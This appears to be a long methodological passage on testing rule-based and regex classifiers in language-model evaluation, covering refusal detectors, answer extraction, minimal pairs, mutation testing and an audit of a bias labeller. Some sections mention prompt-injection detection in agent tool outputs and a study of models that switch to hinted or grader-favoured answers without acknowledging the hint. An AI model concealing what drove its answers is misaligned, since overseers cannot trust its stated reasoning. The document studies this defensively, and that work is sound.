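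Leaving unreadable responses out of the calculation can be just as misleading as counting them as wrong. On a CTI-Bench task, the extractor could extract an answer from only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses. Both were correct, so the benchmark's method gave Gemma-4 100%. Counting the unreadable responses as wrong would have given 0.2%. When Berriche and colleagues standardised the prompt, generation settings and scoring, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

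A default can also be hidden inside a single rule. In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether transactions in synthetic bank data were part of a money-laundering scheme, then used regexes to check 1,000 of the models' written explanations. One check was meant to require at least two kinds of structural marker, meaning words that point to a pattern of transfers. However, its original version would pass any non-empty explanation with a verdict of "benign", even "Nothing unusual here, so benign".

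The researchers removed this automatic pass and ran the checks again. The number of explanations with a wrong verdict that passed all the checks on wording fell from 303 to 298. The rerun showed that the fault had made little difference, because nearly all the explanations that had benefited from it contained enough markers anyway.

The scoring program had a second such default, which treated a missing verdict as "benign". With one prompt, Qwen3.5-27B returned nothing for 38.7% of the transactions, mostly because the requests were too long for the system running it. The program counted these missing responses as correct whenever the transaction was benign. The paper's separate error breakdown avoids this by giving missing responses their own category.

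### Formatting and encoding

Many chatbots and word processors write "can’t" with a curved apostrophe, but the detector's list has "I can't" with a straight one. The two look almost identical, but a computer stores them as different characters, so the detector labels "I can’t open that link" an answer. A line break or a pair of asterisks in the middle of a phrase can cause the same error. Normalising the text first prevents these errors if the author anticipated the variation.

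Differences in format affect grading on a large scale. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) tested regex grading on 36 language models and 15 tasks. They instructed each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, extracted the answer with a regex, and compared it with a reference answer. They used a large language model to judge which responses were correct, and its judgements matched those of human annotators on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212.

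Regex grading can reject a correct response at two stages. The regex may fail to find an answer, or the program may fail to match the answer it found with the reference. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the models lost at each stage.

| Model | Type of task | Total lost | No answer found | Answer found but not matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | Mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
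| Gemma-3 27B | Finding an answer in a passage | 28.7 | 0.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | Multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |

Llama-3 70B often ignored the required format in mathematics. The much smaller Llama-3 8B lost only 5.4 points on the same tasks, so a more capable model is not necessarily easier to grade. Gemma-3 27B followed the format almost perfectly, but Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that models like it often gave wordy answers, which the program could not match with a short reference. If the reference is "Paris", for example, "Final answer: The delegates signed the treaty in Paris" may not count. Monitoring only how often the regex failed to find an answer would not have revealed this problem in Gemma's results.

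These losses also changed the models' rankings. On multiple-choice tasks, regex grading moved Qwen-3 32B down about 18 places among the 36 models and Gemma-3 4B up about 6.

A stricter comparison can reduce a score to almost zero. RedSage-Bench, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, calculates several scores from the same responses. Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the entire response had to equal the correct letter, and 80.0% when it only had to begin with that letter. Exact matching also causes problems with numbers, since "18", "18.0" and "$18" are different strings, and checkers for mathematical answers need special code to treat them as equal.

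Encoding can also corrupt the labels that testers use to measure a classifier. Liu compared detectors for prompt injection and needed to know which tool outputs contained planted instructions. The first version of the labelling program searched each output for the exact text of the attack. But the AgentDojo benchmark writes its outputs in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and converting text to YAML can move line breaks and add symbols before certain characters. The program therefore labelled as harmless every output that carried one of the three attack templates.

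The final test set contains 432 attacked outputs, 144 from each template, and 585 harmless ones. If one template's 144 attacks were mislabelled as harmless, a perfect detector would appear to raise 144 false alarms on 729 harmless outputs, a false-positive rate of about 20%. Liu solved the problem by making each tool call twice, once with the attack and once without, and labelling an output as attacked if the results differed. This method needs no assumptions about how the format changes the text.

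### Patterns that stand for a different concept

The detector uses apologies as a sign of refusal, so it misclassifies the reply "Sorry, I misread your question. The answer is 12." The pattern correctly matches the apology, but the label is wrong because the chatbot went on to answer the question.

The checks on money-laundering explanations have a similar limitation. With the automatic pass removed, they accepted 84.5% of explanations that reached the right verdict and 56.2% of those that reached the wrong one. The sample deliberately included many errors, so these are not everyday rates. The regexes match the vocabulary of a good analysis, which a model can use and still be wrong. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B called a harmless transaction suspicious in an explanation full of terms such as "dominant hub" and "fan-out". Nitarach and colleagues point out that the checks do not verify that the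 transaction data supports the explanation.

Young's study of hints examines this problem in the most detail. Its 10,276 cases come from 12 models, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions first without a hint and then with five types of hint. Young calls a trace "faithful" if it acknowledges the hint.

The 38 regexes classified 74.4% of the traces as faithful, and the language-model judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, classified 69.7% as faithful. Young's third classifier was a pipeline that accepted every regex match and sent the remaining traces to the panel of three language models. It classified 82.6% as faithful.

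The table breaks down the rates for the pipeline and Claude by type of hint.

| Type of hint | Traces | Faithful according to the pipeline | Faithful according to Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (someone else favours the answer) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency (the model supposedly gave the answer before) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata (data attached to the question points to the answer) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
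| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader (information about the grading points to the answer) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The table leaves out the regex-only results because Young's figures for them are inconsistent. The rates for the five hint types average 81.9% when weighted by number of traces, well above the stated total of 74.4%. The 96.8% figure for regexes on sycophancy hints is therefore uncertain, but the pipeline and Claude figures agree with their totals.

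For sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Claude are 43.4 points apart. The pipeline alone classified 883 traces as faithful, and Claude alone classified 2 as faithful. If they were measuring the same thing with occasional random mistakes, the disagreements should be less one-sided.

According to Young, the regexes match any words about the hint, while Claude checks whether the trace presents the hint as a reason for the answer. In one typical pattern, a model notes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry, and writes that it also arrived at B. The regexes match "professor suggested", but Claude judges that the trace gives the chemistry as the reason and mentions the professor's opinion only in passing.

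A trace can also show dependence on a hint without obviously mentioning it. In one trace, the model favoured an answer because it suited the "expected format". That phrase contains none of the keywords for metadata hints, but Claude took it as an indirect reference to one. Such cases help explain why Claude's rate is higher than the pipeline's only for metadata hints.

Neither classifier can show whether the model used the hint, because both examine only what it wrote. Since every model in these cases had switched to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced many of the traces in which the model credits independent analysis.

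The choice of classifier affects which models look most faithful. The pipeline ranks Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while Claude ranks it seventh. OLMo-3.1-32B is ninth in the pipeline's ranking and third in Claude's. The regexes alone also put these two models first and ninth. The rank correlation between the pipeline and Claude is 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90. Young had no human labels to show which classifier was right, and considers both readings defensible.

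Adding more patterns cannot close the gap for the sycophancy hints, because a new pattern can only add matches. At best, it would resolve the 2 cases that only Claude called faithful. The 883 cases in which the pipeline found a mention but Claude found no dependence would remain, and the new pattern might add to them.

The phrase "the professor suggested B" can appear both in a trace that relies on the professor and in one that does not, so removing patterns does not solve the problem either. Adding an exception for phrases such as "I also arrive at" would probably correct some errors. But a model can present its analysis as independent in many ways, and the difference between the two kinds of trace often lies in how one part of the argument supports another, which no fixed phrase reliably marks.

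Matching totals would not prove that the gap had closed, either. For grader hints, the pipeline and Claude gave faithfulness rates only 2.9 points apart but disagreed about 543 of the 2,829 traces. The pipeline alone called 313 of these faithful and Claude alone called 230 faithful, so most of the disagreements cancelled out.

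## Writing test cases meant to break a rule

A tester can use each known cause of error to think of inputs that might expose it, but still has to turn those ideas into test cases for a particular set of rules. In the procedure below, the tester compares the rules with a definition of the label and looks for inputs where the two give different results.

1. Define the label without mentioning the rules.
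2. List the assumptions behind each rule.
3. Write a minimal pair against each assumption, and include probes for both false positives and false negatives.
4. Write down each probe's correct label before running the classifier.
5. Have a second person label any probe that someone might dispute.
6. Run the classifier and record each failure by its cause.

### Probing the refusal detector

For the refusal detector, a refusal is already defined as a reply that declines, for any reason, to do what the user asked. This definition uses none of the detector's three phrases. If it described a refusal as a reply in which the chatbot says it can't do something, the tester would probably never think of "That is not something I'll help with". The definition doesn't cover replies that do only part of what the user asked, so the tester has to decide how to label those first. Here, declining any part of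 the request counts as a refusal.

The detector's phrases and its default label rest on several assumptions. This table has a minimal pair against each of five.

| Assumption | What the user wanted | Reply | Correct label | Detector's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't" introduces something the chatbot won't do | A one-line recommendation of a soup | "I can't recommend this soup enough." | answer | refusal |
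| | The same | "I can't recommend this soup." | refusal | refusal |
| Every refusal contains a listed phrase | Help with a tax return | "That is not something I'll help with." | refusal | answer |
| | The same | "That is something I'll help with." | answer | answer |
| Chatbots write "cannot" as one word | An attached file opened | "I can not open the file." | refusal | answer |
| | The same | "I can now open the file." | answer | answer |
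| "I" is the chatbot | A line of dialogue for a trapped miner | "I cannot move this rock." | answer | refusal |
| | The same | "I cannot write this line." | refusal | refusal |
| The reply alone settles the label | To know if a museum opens on Mondays | "Sorry, no." | answer | refusal |
| | A museum ticket booked | "Sorry, no." | refusal | refusal |

The detector gives both replies in every pair the same label, so it gets exactly one of each pair wrong, with three false positives and two false negatives in total. Its score of five out of ten looks better than it is, because a program that labels everything "answer" would also get five. If a pair counts as correct only when both labels are right, the detector and that program both score zero out of five.

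When testing a rule that detects refusals, the tester has to store the user's request along with the reply, because the same reply can be a refusal or an answer. "I can't recommend this soup" is a refusal if the user wanted a recommendation, but an answer if the user asked whether the soup was any good. A rule that uses only the reply will give both cases the same label, so it will get one of them wrong.

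Fixing the labels in advance guards against bias from a rule's author, who may want to excuse a failure, or from a tester, who may want to find one after spending an hour trying to break the rule. A second labeller should see the request, the reply and the definition, but not the first person's label or the detector's. The second labeller might object that "I can now open the file" doesn't show that the chatbot opened anything. Under the definition, this doesn't change the label, because the reply doesn't decline anything.

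If the definition doesn't settle a dispute over a probe, the tester should rewrite it or set it aside. Setting it aside does no harm here, because a disputed probe can't demonstrate a fault, though leaving out unclear items would distort an estimated error rate. The tester should keep a list of disputed probes, because they show where the definition is vague.

Recording failures by cause shows how many distinct faults the tests have found. The detector fails on the soup sentence because it gets the scope of a negation wrong, and on the miner's line because it ignores who is speaking. Ten more sentences like the one about soup would add ten failures without revealing another fault.

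### Producing probes in quantity

Writing pairs by hand is slow, and one person tends to think of the same few failures. Several methods can produce more.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | A sentence with slots, and words for each slot | Every combination, with its label | Learned models |
| Contrast sets | Examples from an existing dataset | Near copies with a different correct label | Learned models |
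| Word and character changes | Examples from an existing dataset | Near copies, most of which should keep their label | Learned models |
| Regex string generation | A regex | Strings that it accepts and strings that it rejects | Regexes |
| Writing by a language model | A definition and instructions | New examples for a judge to check | Learned models |
| Comparing classifiers | Two classifiers and unlabelled text | Inputs on which the two disagree | Software in general |

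The methods for testing learned models also work on rules because they need only a classifier's inputs and outputs. Rules are easier to test because the tester can read them and see which changes to a text could affect the label. Failures are also easier to interpret. When a learned model fails a hard test, the fault may lie in its training data, as Potts notes. Written rules have no training data, so if they fail a valid test, the fault is in the rules or in the decision to use rules at all.

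### Templates and functional tests

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) includes the template `I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}`. With two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service"), it produces 12 sentences, all unfavourable. Google's commercial sentiment classifier was wrong on 76.4% of a larger set of such sentences.

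Six of those twelve sentences contain "I can't", so the refusal detector would classify them as refusals if a chatbot wrote them in a restaurant review. But all six run the same test on the detector. Replacing "food" with "flight" might change the output of a learned model, which can respond to any word, but none of the detector's rules contains either word. In tests of rule-based classifiers, slots are mostly useful where they vary the text that a rule or an exception matches.

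The template belongs to a method called CheckList, in which the tester fills in a grid. The rows are abilities that the task requires, such as handling negation, names or typing errors. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known labels.
- An invariance test changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the label, and checks that the output stays the same.
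- A directional test changes an input in a way that should have a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, for example, shouldn't make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance tests take little effort because the tester doesn't need to know the correct label, only that the change preserves it. For example, one of the detector's original eight replies is "Sorry, making phone calls is beyond what I am able to do." Without the first word, it is still a refusal, but the detector labels it an answer.

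Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether CheckList helps by asking 18 people with experience in language technology to spend two hours looking for bugs in a model that detects duplicate questions. Six worked unaided, six received the list of abilities, and six received both the list and the template tools. The table gives averages per person.

| Group | Tests written | Examples per test | Bugs worth fixing |
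|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 |
| List of abilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came with the list. With the template tools, participants produced about 40 times as many examples per test but found, on average, less than one additional bug each. With six people in each group, that difference in bugs could easily be chance. Participants also rated the severity of their own bugs, although a new rater reached nearly the same totals. These results are a reason for rule testers to finish the list of assumptions before generating examples.

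*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a suite of such tests for hate-speech classifiers. The researchers collected 59 candidate behaviours from earlier research and from interviews with 21 staff of organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees said moderation systems flag people who quote a hateful comment to object to it, and the suite has two tests for this. Of its 29 tests, 18 contain hateful text and 11 contain harmless text that resembles it. The researchers made each harmless case by changing a hateful one as little as possible, for example from "I hate immigrants" to "I love immigrants".

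A tester needs probes for both kinds of error. In these results, SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, correctly accepted 96.2% of harmless sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", while the other three classifiers accepted 12.8% at most. But SiftNinja accepted nearly everything and caught only 9.0% of the hateful cases. A tester who probed only for false positives would have ranked it first of the four, although its overall score was the lowest. Röttger and colleagues also caution that passing a test shows only the absence of one particular weakness.

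Probes that depend on wording may not work when translated. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the suite to ten languages but left out the tests of reclaimed slurs and of slurs with a harmless second meaning, because most of the languages had no direct equivalents. A French version of the refusal detector would need probes based on French idioms rather than translations of English ones such as "I can't recommend this soup enough."

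### Small changes to existing text

Template sentences are short and plain, unlike many real replies. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. To make one, someone edits examples from an existing dataset just enough to change each one's correct label, so the rest of the text keeps its natural length and style. A tester could take a long reply that includes "I'm unable to open attachments", change "unable" to "able", adjust whatever no longer fits, and check that the detector's label changes too.

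*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) uses a similar design to test classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Three of the four test sets for harmful replies pair each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a classifier that responds only to the topic can do no better than chance.

Other edits should not change the label. *A new way to test how well AI systems classify text* (Chandler, 2025) describes software from MIT that rewrites a sentence, uses a large language model to check whether the meaning is the same, and keeps the rewrite if the classifier's label has changed. Most of the successful rewrites changed a single word. In some applications, about 30 of the 30,000 words in the vocabulary accounted for almost half of the changed labels. Much of the research went into finding those words,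 but a tester of written rules can skip the search because the influential words are the ones in the rules.

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, used 15 kinds of edit to test whether language models had learned simple rules such as "contains the word 'receive'". The edits include swapping letters ("recieve"), inserting a space ("fro g"), substituting a synonym ("shrub" for "bush") and extending a word ("parisian" for "paris"). They work equally well against written rules, but the correct label after an edit depends on the concept being tested. Misspelling "receive" as "recieve" should change the label if the rule looks for that word, but a typing error in a refusal shouldn't change the label if the rule looks for refusals.

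### Inputs that tell two rules apart

Sherburn and colleagues needed these edits even to specify their rules. The ordinary inputs in their dataset, ArticulateRules, are five lower-case words or digits, so showing whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" is case-sensitive requires an input with "DOG" in it.

The refusal detector's perfect score has the same weakness. A much cruder detector that looks for "sorry" or the letters "I can" would also label all eight of the original replies correctly. The reply "I can now open the file" distinguishes the two detectors, because only the crude one labels it a refusal.

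Testing can never eliminate every alternative rule. Sherburn and colleagues give the example of a rule that looks for "lizard" and another that looks for "lizard" or "zyrpluk", a made-up word. The two rules agree on every input anyone is likely to try. A tester should concentrate on alternatives that someone might plausibly have written.

A tester who has two classifiers, such as an old phrase list and a new one, can run both on many unlabelled replies and read only the replies they disagree on. If they disagree on 300 out of 10,000, the tester reads only those 300. For each of these replies that has a clear label, one of the two classifiers is wrong. Software engineers call this differential testing. *Improving Software Quality for Regular Expression Matching Tools Using Automated Combinatorial Testing* applies it to several versions of grep, a program that finds lines of text matching a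 regex. All versions should give the same result for an ordinary pattern, so a difference points to a bug.

Two refusal detectors may also disagree because their authors defined refusals differently, as with Young's regexes and language-model judge. And the method can't find errors that both detectors make. For example, if neither author thought of "That is not something I'll help with", both phrase lists will miss it.

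### Strings generated from a regex

A program can invent plausible alternatives to a regex. In *Fault-based test generation for regular expressions by mutation*, Arcaini, Gargantini and Riccobene present MutRex, a tool that creates mutants of a regex, each with a small change that imitates a common mistake. It has 14 kinds of change, including switching between upper and lower case, dropping a range of characters and altering a number of repetitions. MutRex converts the original and the mutant into automata, which are formal machines that read a string one character at a time and accept or reject it. It then picks a string that only one of the two accepts.

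Suppose an author wants to match three digits, a full stop and three more digits, but mistakenly writes `[0-9]{3}.[0-9]{3}`, in which the unescaped full stop matches any character. One mutant adds a backslash before the full stop so that it matches only a full stop. The string "123A456" distinguishes the two, since the original accepts it and the mutant rejects it. MutRex cannot determine which is right, but an author who sees "123A456" in the list of accepted strings will know at once that the original is wrong.

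EGRET, a tool from *Generating Evil Test Strings for Regular Expressions* (Larson and Kirk, 2016), changes the strings instead of the regex. As Arcaini and colleagues describe it, EGRET takes strings that the regex accepts, changes characters and the number of repetitions, and gives the regex's author separate lists of accepted and rejected strings to read through.

Arcaini and colleagues gave each tool five seconds for each of 170 regexes. MutRex's strings distinguished about 99% of the mutants from the originals, compared with 59.6% for EGRET's. The comparison favours MutRex because the mutants come from its own list of mistakes. MutRex produced no strings in about 19% of runs, whereas EGRET always produced some.

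MutRex doesn't support word boundaries, so it can't process the `\b` in a typical refusal regex. A more basic limit of both tools is that they help check whether a regex matches the strings its author intended, not whether those strings indicate a refusal. They might expose a misplaced bracket in a refusal pattern, but nothing in the pattern would lead them to the sentence about soup.

### Probes written by language models

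A language model can write probes from an instruction as simple as "Write fifty refusals that don't contain 'sorry', 'cannot' or 'can't'". An LLM judge, preferably a different model, then uses the written definition to label each reply without seeing the intended label. The tester discards any reply where the judge's label differs from the intended one.

Language models can also generate variations on test cases that people write. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to detect sentences in which a character in a story is injured. They hired people to write descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, then used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase them. For each one, they kept sampling until they had 5 to 10 paraphrases that the classifier also missed.

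Both steps produced many invalid probes. Writers could submit a passage only if the classifier gave it a low score and they believed it described an injury. Yet labellers marked only 46% of the 1,492 written passages in the training set as injurious, and only 21% of the 12,514 training paraphrases.

### Invalid probes

Some of the drop from 46% to 21% may come from paraphrases that changed the meaning, but the filter probably contributed too. Suppose a model paraphrases 1,000 refusals, and 50 of the results are no longer refusals. The detector correctly labels those 50 as answers, but it also labels 10% of the other 950 as answers. A tester who keeps everything labeled "answer" has 95 real failures and 50 invalid probes. The paraphrases that changed the meaning are 5% of the total but 34% of what the tester keeps. The same thing happens with any method that keeps an edited text because the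 classifier's label changed.

A judge that removes 40 of the 50 invalid probes and none of the valid ones would reduce the share of invalid probes to about 10%. Checkervarty kept examples of harmful replies and of instruction-following only if two LLM judges agreed with the intended label, and checked 30 to 40% of them by hand. A hand check is most useful after the filter, because any invalid probes that remain are ones the judge missed.

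People can check labels more thoroughly when there are fewer test cases. In a later round, Ziegler and colleagues had two people label each rewritten passage and a third break ties. Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of their 3,901 cases. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases, all but 22. The researchers removed those 22 and all others from the same templates, 173 cases in total, to keep coverage equal across protected groups.

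A correctly labeled probe is useless if the classifier would never receive text like it. Röttger and colleagues let their annotators flag cases as unrealistic, and no case got more than one flag. Whether a probe is realistic depends on where the text comes from. People on social media respell words to get past moderators, so "k i l l" is a realistic probe for a hate-speech filter. A chatbot rarely spaces out the letters of "sorry", though measuring how often it does requires a sample of real replies.

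Some impossible inputs come from testing one part of the program in isolation. If the program converts every reply to lower case before it applies a regex, a tester who runs the regex alone on "I CAN'T DO THAT" will record a failure that can't happen in practice. Sending test cases through the whole program avoids this.

### Coverage and mutation score

Coverage is the share of rules that at least one test causes to fire. A stricter version also counts the alternatives inside each rule. *How Well Are Regular Expressions Tested in the Wild?* (Wang and Stolee, 2018) gives the example of `-d|--data`, which matches either of two command-line options. One matching string and one non-matching string test both outcomes but leave one of the options untested.

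Wang and Stolee examined 1,225 Java projects and found that the tests ran only 16.8% of the places where the code matches text against a regex. For 72.7% of the 15,096 regexes that were run, the tests used only matching strings or only non-matching ones, and the median regex was tested with two strings. They cite a bug report about the pattern `\d+\.d+`, in which the second "d" lacks its backslash, so the pattern matches "1.d" but not "1.5". Anyone aiming for full coverage would have had to write a test with the letter "d" after the full stop, and would probably have noticed the mistake.

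High coverage doesn't guarantee that tests will find faults, though. The refusal detector's original eight replies trigger all three rules and the default but expose no faults. *Etna* (2026), which describes a platform for comparing test data generators, cites evidence that higher code coverage doesn't always mean better bug finding. It instead measures how many deliberately introduced faults the tests catch.

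That measure is the mutation score. A test kills a mutant if the original and the mutant give different outputs for it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original on every input, so no test can kill them, and the calculation leaves these equivalent mutants out:

mutation score = non-equivalent mutants killed / all non-equivalent mutants

Here are eight mutants of the refusal detector, with each mutant's results on the original eight replies and on the ten probes in the table of minimal pairs.

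| Deliberate change to the detector | Original eight replies | Ten probes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "sorry" | killed | killed |
| Delete "I cannot" | killed | killed |
| Delete "I can't" | killed | killed |
| Stop ignoring capitalisation | killed | killed |
| Shorten "I cannot" to "cannot" | survives | survives |
| Shorten "I can't" to "can't" | survives | survives |
| Search only the first sentence | survives | survives |
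| Swap the order of two rules | equivalent | equivalent |

Both sets kill four of the seven non-equivalent mutants, a score of 57%. Three more tests would kill the rest: "You cannot miss the station", "You can't miss the station" and "Your draft reads well. I can't send it for you, though."

The ten probes expose five errors and the original replies expose none, yet the two sets have the same mutation score. The score measures how well tests detect changes to the rules, which is useful when someone edits the rules later. It reveals an existing fault only if a mutant happens to be closer to what the author should have written. With the three extra tests the score is 100%, but the detector still labels "That is not something I'll help with" as an answer, because no mutant adds a missing phrase.

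## An audit of a labeller that had scored 100 out of 100

A tester can search text that a classifier has already labelled for places where its rules probably failed, instead of inventing inputs. Alam (2026) did this in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* with a set of rules that had matched 100 out of 100 hand labels. The search found a type of error that earlier checks had reported as never happening.

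### The task and the rules

Alam was re-testing a method for reducing social bias in language models from *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026). Attention heads are small components that pass information between the words a model is processing. The method looks for heads that contribute strongly to biased answers but not to unbiased ones, and masks them by setting their output to zero. Han and colleagues reported that this cut the share of unfair direct answers from 57.9% to 28.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.7% to 10.8% for Qwen-2.5-7B.

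Both studies used forced-choice questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" A response is unfair if it picks a group and fair if it declines or hedges. Han and colleagues had a language model assign the labels, whereas Alam wrote rules. The original rules used only the first 250 characters of a response, or about 40 words, and assigned one of three labels:

- "Unfair" if the response opened with a group's name, or named exactly one of the two groups without hedging.
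- "Fair" if it contained a phrase associated with refusing or hedging.
- "Unclassifiable" otherwise.

The study's main measure is the number of unfair responses divided by the number labelled either fair or unfair. Alam reports unclassifiable responses separately. An earlier version of the analysis counted them as not unfair, which made a model appear fairer when masking had damaged it so badly that it wrote nonsense.

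### The early checks

Alam labelled 100 of Qwen's responses by hand, and the rules agreed on 95. All five disagreements involved the "unclassifiable" label, so the rules had never confused fair with unfair. Alam then adjusted the rules to fit the same 100 responses, which raised agreement to 100 out of 100. Alam calls this figure optimistic in a code comment.

Alam's labelling sheet also displayed the rules' output, which can introduce a large bias. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), GPT-4's measured F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when crowdworkers saw its suggested labels. The crowdworkers were assigning themes to quotations from community discussions, which leaves more room for interpretation than deciding whether a response picks a group, so the effect on Alam's labels was probably smaller.

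The next check was better designed because Alam labelled 30 of Llama's direct answers after finalising the rules and without seeing their output. The rules' labels matched Alam's on 27 answers, and the other three were marked unclassifiable, so again the rules never confused fair with unfair. But only about a fifth of Llama's direct answers were fair. If six of these 30 were fair, having no false positives (fair responses labelled "unfair") is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

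Neither sample came from the files that Alam later scored for the main results. The 100 responses came from an earlier experiment, and the 30 came from Llama with no heads masked. Alam then used the rules to label Llama's output under ten random masks, although nobody had checked them on any masked output from that model.

### Searching 3,932 real responses

Alam next scanned all 3,932 stored responses for three patterns that the rules handled badly. The models had written every one of these responses during the experiments.

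| Pattern | Example | Original label | Correct label | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | "Leadership quality isn't defined by race" | unclassifiable | fair | 26 |
| Comparison of both groups | "I believe X are lazier than Y" | unclassifiable | unfair | 18 |
| Denial that opens with a group's name | "Rich people are not inherently more intelligent than poor people" | unfair | fair | 15 |

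The short refusals contain none of the listed refusal phrases. In the comparisons, X and Y stand for group names. The comparisons don't open with a group's name, and they name two groups instead of one, so neither rule for "unfair" applies. The denials do open with a group's name, and the rule that checks for this ignores the "not" that follows.

All three errors distort the share of unfair responses. Suppose 60 of 80 responses, or 75.0%, are truly unfair. If the rules mark one short refusal as unclassifiable, the measured share rises to 60/79, or 75.9%. If they miss one comparison, it falls to 59/79, or 74.7%. If they label one denial "unfair", it rises to 61/80, or 76.3%.

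The mislabelled denials have the largest effect per response but, more importantly, they are harder to notice. Readers can tell that the rules are working poorly when many responses are unclassifiable, but a denial labelled "unfair" looks like any other unfair response in the results. Neither early check had found any errors of this kind.

Those checks could easily have missed the denials by chance. The 15 cases make up about 0.4% of the stored responses, so a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about two-thirds of the time. A targeted search can find such cases however rare they are, but only if they match its patterns. The 59 cases are 1.5% of all responses, but the labeller's overall error rate could be much higher.

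A tester could also have found the problem with denials by writing a minimal pair, such as "Rich people are more intelligent" and "Rich people are not more intelligent". The pair would have shown that the rule ignores negation, but not whether the models ever write such denials or which of the study's results the denials affect.

### The repair

Alam's first patch for the comparisons did not handle negation. It would have labelled a sentence such as "I believe women are not more honest than men" as unfair, an error much like the one with denials that the audit had just found. Alam rejected this patch before using it and added three rules that handle negation, one for each pattern.

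The new rules run only after a separate check for damaged text. One response began "Negotiation skills aren't not about race" and later contained "the the". Without that check, a rule for short refusals might have labelled it "fair", and a malfunction would have counted as good behaviour.

To measure the new rules' precision, Alam labelled 56 of the flagged responses by hand without seeing the rules' output.

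| New rule | Times it fired | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 26 | 21 | 81% |
| Comparisons | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| Denials | 7 | 5 | 71% |

Across 175 hand-labelled responses, the repair corrected 36 labels and made 4 correct labels wrong. The table shows nine wrong labels from the new rules, so the other five responses were presumably mislabelled before the repair too. The rule for denials fired seven times, although the audit had found 15 cases. Alam does not explain the difference, and the rule may leave some denials uncorrected.

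Alam published the figures without adding exceptions for the nine wrong results, reasoning that fitting the rules to this sample would repeat the mistake behind the score of 100 out of 100. This left at least one known error in place. A 641-character response that hedges at length also contains a comparison, so the repaired rules label it unfair, although Alam had labelled it unclassifiable by hand. But Alam could then test the repaired rules on a new sample without having tuned them further.

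### A blind sample from the right files

For the final check, Alam drew 120 responses from the files behind the main results and labelled them without seeing the rules' output. The sample covered both models and all 13 conditions tested on each: one with no masking, and 12 that masked either the heads that Han and colleagues' method selects, a contrasting set of heads, or one of ten random sets.

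| | Original rules | Repaired rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the hand labels | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| 95% interval for agreement | 77% to 90% | 79% to 92% |
| Fair responses labelled "unfair" | 4 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| Unfair responses labelled "fair" | 4 of 91 | 4 of 91 |
| Responses labelled "unclassifiable" | 13 | 11 |

The original rules had a false-positive rate of 16% on this sample, although two earlier checks had found no false positives. The repaired rules still mislabelled three of the 25 fair responses, so the audit and repair had not fixed every cause. With so few fair responses, the 95% interval for the repaired rules' false-positive rate runs from 4% to 30%.

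The repaired rules agreed with only three more hand labels than the original rules did, which could easily be chance. A much larger improvement was unlikely because a random sample of 120 stored responses would contain only about two of the 59 cases from the audit. The 36 corrections and 4 regressions are better evidence that the repair helped.

Alam alone assigned the hand labels and developed the rules. If Alam had an unusual idea of what counts as hedging, both the rules and the hand labels could reflect it, and the agreement figures would not show the problem. Han and colleagues checked their language-model judge against the majority vote of five experts on 200 responses. The judge agreed with the experts on 97% of direct answers and 91% of answers with step-by-step reasoning, but these figures aren't directly comparable with Alam's because Han and colleagues used different responses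 and only two labels.

### Responses longer than the window

The blind sample also revealed a problem that the repair did not address. The repaired rules agreed with the hand labels on 88 of the 97 responses that fitted within the 250-character window (90.7%), but on only 16 of the 23 longer ones (69.6%). The second figure is imprecise because there were so few longer responses, and its Wilson interval runs from 49% to 84%.

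Masking makes this difference more serious because it changes how much the models write. When Alam masked the heads the method selects, Qwen's average response grew from about 21 tokens to 47, and the share of responses that ran past the window rose from 13.8% to 47.5%. The labeller was therefore probably less accurate for the masked model than for the unmasked baseline.

Under the repaired rules, masking raised Qwen's share of unfair responses by 1.3 percentage points. Alam estimated that the increase was between 1.3 and 8.7 points after correcting for the window, depending on the assumptions. The correction moves the result further from the large reduction that Han and colleagues reported, but it relies on error rates estimated from only eight fair and eight unfair long responses.

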